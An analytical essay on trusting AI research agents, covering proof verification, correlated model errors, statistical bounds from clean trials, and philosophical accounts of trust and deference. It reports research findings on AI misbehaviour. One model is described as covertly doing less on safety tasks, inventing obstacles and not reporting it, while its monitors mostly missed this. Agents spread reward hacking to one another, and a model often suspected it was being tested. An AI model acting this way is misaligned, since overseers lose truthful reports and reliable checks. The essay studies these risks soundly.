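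Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the model's failure rate. That was too strong, since OpenAI published how many problems it had tried, and the model evidently produced nothing worth releasing for more than nine in ten of them. But nobody outside the company knows how often the model writes a convincing proof that is wrong. Suppose it did so on only one in 100 of the problems it couldn't solve. With 4,000 attempts, about 37 of the 372 released results would be false. Lean would reject false proofs, so all 37 would be among the 216 results without a complete certificate, and about one in six of those would be wrong.

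Only specialists can check these results. If each result took one specialist two weeks, the whole set would take about nine years of full-time work. Mathematicians could divide the work, but only a handful of people may be qualified to judge a particular result, and they have their own research to do. The Association for Human Mathematics protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that people widely mocked that sentence and that the group doesn't speak for the whole profession. The complaint is a poor objection to the results, since mathematicians have never needed permission to prove things, but it is a fairer objection to who has to check them. OpenAI has said it will pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

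OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. This matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because readers can judge a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If the 722 manuscripts had been about new drugs, readers would have needed to know what else the agent had tried.

### Whether an agent does its best

A mathematical agent that doesn't try very hard will find fewer proofs, but this won't make any of its proofs wrong. In other kinds of research, low effort can mislead people, because an agent that gives up early may report that an idea doesn't work.

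*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a case of this in the company's own model. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

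Changing the stated purpose therefore cut the work by more than a third, and the model didn't report that it was doing less. Someone who saw only the safety version would probably have concluded that the task was hard. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and conceded that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

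The finding is more credible because publishing it was against the company's interest. It concerns one model and one kind of work, so it doesn't show whether agents also hold back on cancer research. But it does show that an agent's effort can depend on what the work is for, a problem ordinary instruments don't have. A thermometer gives the same reading whatever the purpose, so a laboratory doesn't have to recalibrate it for each new one. Matched tasks can expose an agent that works less hard for some purposes, but only if researchers think to test those purposes.

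### Judging research

An agent that plans its own work also has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* by asking models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one below it.

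The experts' labels can be wrong about which proposal is better, and a human score of 77% suggests that experts often disagree among themselves. Some models could in principle have good taste that differs from the experts'. It seems more likely that the models are bad at this, since a good judge would probably match the experts more often than a coin flip would.

Agents do much better when a score shows whether an idea has worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A user therefore has more reason to trust an agent's claim that a method raised a score than its claim that the method is promising.

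### Agents that share mistakes

One agent can check another's work, but how much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs.

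Some of this agreement probably arises because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which people would also choose, or because the answer key is wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it favoured models that resembled it. Both studies are from 2025, so the figures for current models may differ.

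Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions with four possible answers. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. Now suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. They will agree on a wrong answer about once in 42 questions, or seven times as often. A user who accepts only the answers both models agree on would be wrong on 2.8% of them instead of 0.4%. The second model still helps, because a user who relied on one model would be wrong 10% of the time.

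Agents that work together can also pick up faults from one another. One such fault is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had learned to cheat also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

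This is worse than the copying Goldman worried about, because an honest agent in a team may become dishonest, whereas his followers added no evidence but did no harm. A laboratory that uses agents to check other agents' work should probably give the checkers only the claim and the data, without showing them how the work was done. That wouldn't remove mistakes the models shared from the start, and the formula for correlated readings implies that adding more agents with the same fault would hardly help.

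### What 300 clean trials can show

Before relying on an agent, a laboratory might try it on 300 tasks and find no failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, then:

- chance of no failures in 300 trials = (1 − p)³⁰⁰
- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 when p is about 0.01

An agent with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. In statistical terms, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a laboratory that wanted a bound of one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

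The bound applies to the agent's later work only if the agent fails as often in use as in the trials. The later tasks may differ from those in the trials, which is the problem biologists had with AlphaFold and damaged proteins. Unlike LIGO's mirrors, an agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests AI systems, describes such awareness in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, but it also acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to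 Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

If the 96% figure held for the laboratory's 300 trials, the agent would have suspected a test in 288 of them. Only the other 12 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With no failures in those 12, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 22%, not the 1% calculated from all 300 trials. An agent that never fails when it suspects a test, and fails 10% of the time otherwise, would have about a 30% chance of passing all 300 trials.

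That is the pessimistic case. A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is in one, and may behave the same either way. If it is just as suspicious during real work, the trials are a fair sample. Their fairness depends on how much suspicion differs between tests and use, and how much behaviour changes with it, neither of which the 96% measures. Developers could try to make tests look more like real work, but they would then depend on their own judgement of what looks real to the model.

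### How researchers decide what to accept

Most researchers have no test results like these for the tools they use. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) describes what 15 researchers did without them. Eleven were doctoral students, and the group's subjects ranged from astrophysics to labour history. In video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they thought aloud while using AI tools to explore the literature on a topic.

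All 15 relied on signs of social credibility. They looked for authors whose earlier work they knew, and if they found none, they considered the methods, the number of citations and the journal. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and references by hand. Ten used AI only for organising and other supporting tasks, and nine insisted on making the important judgements themselves. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not there was a clear answer. "No matter what question you ask, the platform always gives you an answer," said one, who had given up on AI tools after a series of badly grounded replies.

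Eleven of them never settled into trusting a tool and kept checking its output. A neuroscience student said she asked ChatGPT about a reference that did not exist. It apologised and offered more references, which she compared to "fake it till you make it". It also gave her real references that were unrelated to her question, an error that searching for the title would not expose.

The sample was small, and people may check more carefully when someone is watching. The tools also found and summarised papers by humans, so the researchers could judge a paper by its authors. They could not have done this with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which all came from the same model. The approach most of the researchers took to unfamiliar topics would therefore work much less well on an agent's own results. Manual checks would still work, but a researcher who has to check everything herself saves little time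 by using an agent.

### Reserving trust for people

In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) argue that we should rely on AI agents but trust only people and organisations. In their view, an agent has no intentions, free will or moral awareness, so nobody can hold it responsible, and calling it trustworthy is a category mistake. If it gives a wrong result, the people who built, supplied or used it have to answer for that.

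Bruynseels and colleagues don't think an agent is quite like other tools either. A scientist who gets an answer from a protein database can trace it to particular records and then to the experiments behind them. If she asks a model trained on the same database, she usually can't tell which records affected the answer. People can also use the same model for so many purposes that its success with one kind of question is little evidence of how it will do with the next. The researchers therefore propose a "thick" form of reliance. Drivers rely on a car to stop when they brake. If the car has sensors, they may also rely on it to warn them about a pedestrian, because its designers have built in a concern for safety. Scientists can similarly rely on an agent to follow the accepted procedures of their field if its designers have built those in.

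Trust in the designers doesn't require their personal goodwill. Bruynseels and colleagues borrow Katherine Hawley's idea that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will meet it. Passengers can trust a pilot who has never met them because pilots commit themselves to flying safely. Hawley doubted that we can trust organisations, since a company can't take anything personally. Bruynseels and colleagues reply that organisations have commitments too, and can change course when people object.

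OpenAI's release fits this account well. The company committed to correcting errors and withdrew three papers within a day. Mathematicians could trust the company to do that without thinking that the model had promised them anything. Keeping the word "trust" for people also makes it harder for a company to blame its model when something goes wrong.

The account is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to believe a result. OpenAI could be honest about GPT-6 Astra and still not know when the model was holding back, because the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour and it never found the cause. This is close to Koskinen's argument about AlphaFold, that nobody can fully vouch for a system whose workings nobody understands. It is also hard to confirm that designers have built in the right procedures without observing the agent, which may notice that it is being watched.

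### Treating an agent as a witness or an authority

Some philosophers would apply more of what we know about human sources to AI. Bell writes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) that most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that current AI probably has no such intentions. Ori Freiman responded by coining the term "AI-testimony". Rico Hauswald instead revised the concept of an epistemic authority, a source better placed than we are to know about a subject, to include AI systems. An agent's write-up already counts as testimony in the broad sense that covers journal articles, whatever goes on inside the agent.

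Bell suggests deciding when to believe an AI by reasoning about it as if it were a human witness, just as scientists use one thing as a model of another. He thinks new definitions do little to settle the question. The comparison works only as far as the two are alike in the respects that matter. A user might ask whether the agent is competent, whether it did the work it describes and whether it has any reason to hold back. OpenAI's matched tasks in effect tested the model's motives, and the results were useful even if the model has no motives in the ordinary sense. But the comparison fails when we count witnesses, because a thousand copies of one model are closer to a single witness than to a thousand people with different histories.

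Some AI systems are more reliable than human experts, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how far their users should defer to them. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons, because if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her own opinion will probably make her less accurate. Lange rejects this view because he thinks users would come to believe the system infallible and stop noticing when it had missed something they knew. He prefers to treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others.

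Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a scientist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree, their answer is 98% likely to be right, and if they disagree, the agent's answer is still 89% likely to be right. The scientist should therefore accept the agent's answer in both cases, as a preemptionist would tell her to. But she should be less confident when they disagree, so her own opinion is worth keeping even if it never changes which answer she accepts. It can help her decide whether to pay for another experiment.

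Lange concludes that users should defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system may not have considered.

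These conditions are sensible, but the user often can't tell whether they apply. Anyone using GPT-6 Astra for safety research had evidence of bias once OpenAI published its comparison in November 2026, but before then they would have had no reason not to defer to it. Disagreement between two AI systems is a useful warning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share so many errors. An expert is most likely to benefit from having her own reasons, but she may lose them if she defers to the agent for years.

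Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, apply the word "trust" to the agents themselves. They set three conditions: an agent must show that it is competent, its claims must be open to refutation, and it must behave in ways that we would count as intellectual virtues in a person. They don't think it matters whether an agent really has beliefs, because its effects on people are the same either way. All of them work for Google, which sells AI systems and gains if people trust those systems. Their conditions are still reasonable, and a critic who avoids the word "trust" could accept them as conditions for reliance.

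### Rebuilding the checks around agents

Mo thinks scientists should change how they verify research, as they have before. *Nature* made outside peer review compulsory only in 1973, and physicists began to publish statements of who did what when their author lists grew into the thousands. Both changes relied on authors being people who could answer questions and face consequences for misconduct. Since AI agents can't face those consequences, Mo wants records of their work to serve the purpose that reputation serves for people.

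The proposal draws on Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he had found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists could test the structure regardless of where the idea came from. On this view, we don't need to understand how an agent came up with an idea, as long as we can follow the evidence for it. Mo therefore recommends that research software automatically record every prompt, output and decision, and track which conclusions depend on which data. If someone finds a mistake, the software can flag everything that relied on it. Such a record would have immediately shown which of OpenAI's manuscripts depended on the wrong sign. Papers should also name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

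No one could read all these records, so Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and anything suspicious, and a full review of the most important claims. To show the urgency, Mo assumes that agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays the same, so the gap would grow by a factor of about 250 to 30,000 in five years. The calculation is weak because the doubling refers to the length of task that agents can complete, not the amount of work that needs checking. The capacity to check also doesn't stay the same, at least in mathematics, where a program took minutes to check a proof that nobody could have read.

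Records also have limits. The software can accurately record that an agent stopped working on a solution, but the agent's stated reason for stopping is still testimony. OpenAI was able to monitor its own model's work but still mostly missed the lost effort.

Random inspection is the most promising part of the proposal because it avoids the problem with the 300 trials. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 experiments, and people then choose 300 at random and find no faults. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the experiments, or 100, are faulty. The agent may have suspected a test throughout, but it can't have treated those 300 experiments differently, because nobody had chosen them yet. If the inspectors notice only half the faults they see, the bound rises to about 2%. Even a 1% bound offers little reassurance if the conclusion needs every step to be right, as it does in a proof,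 where one wrong sign was enough to sink three papers.
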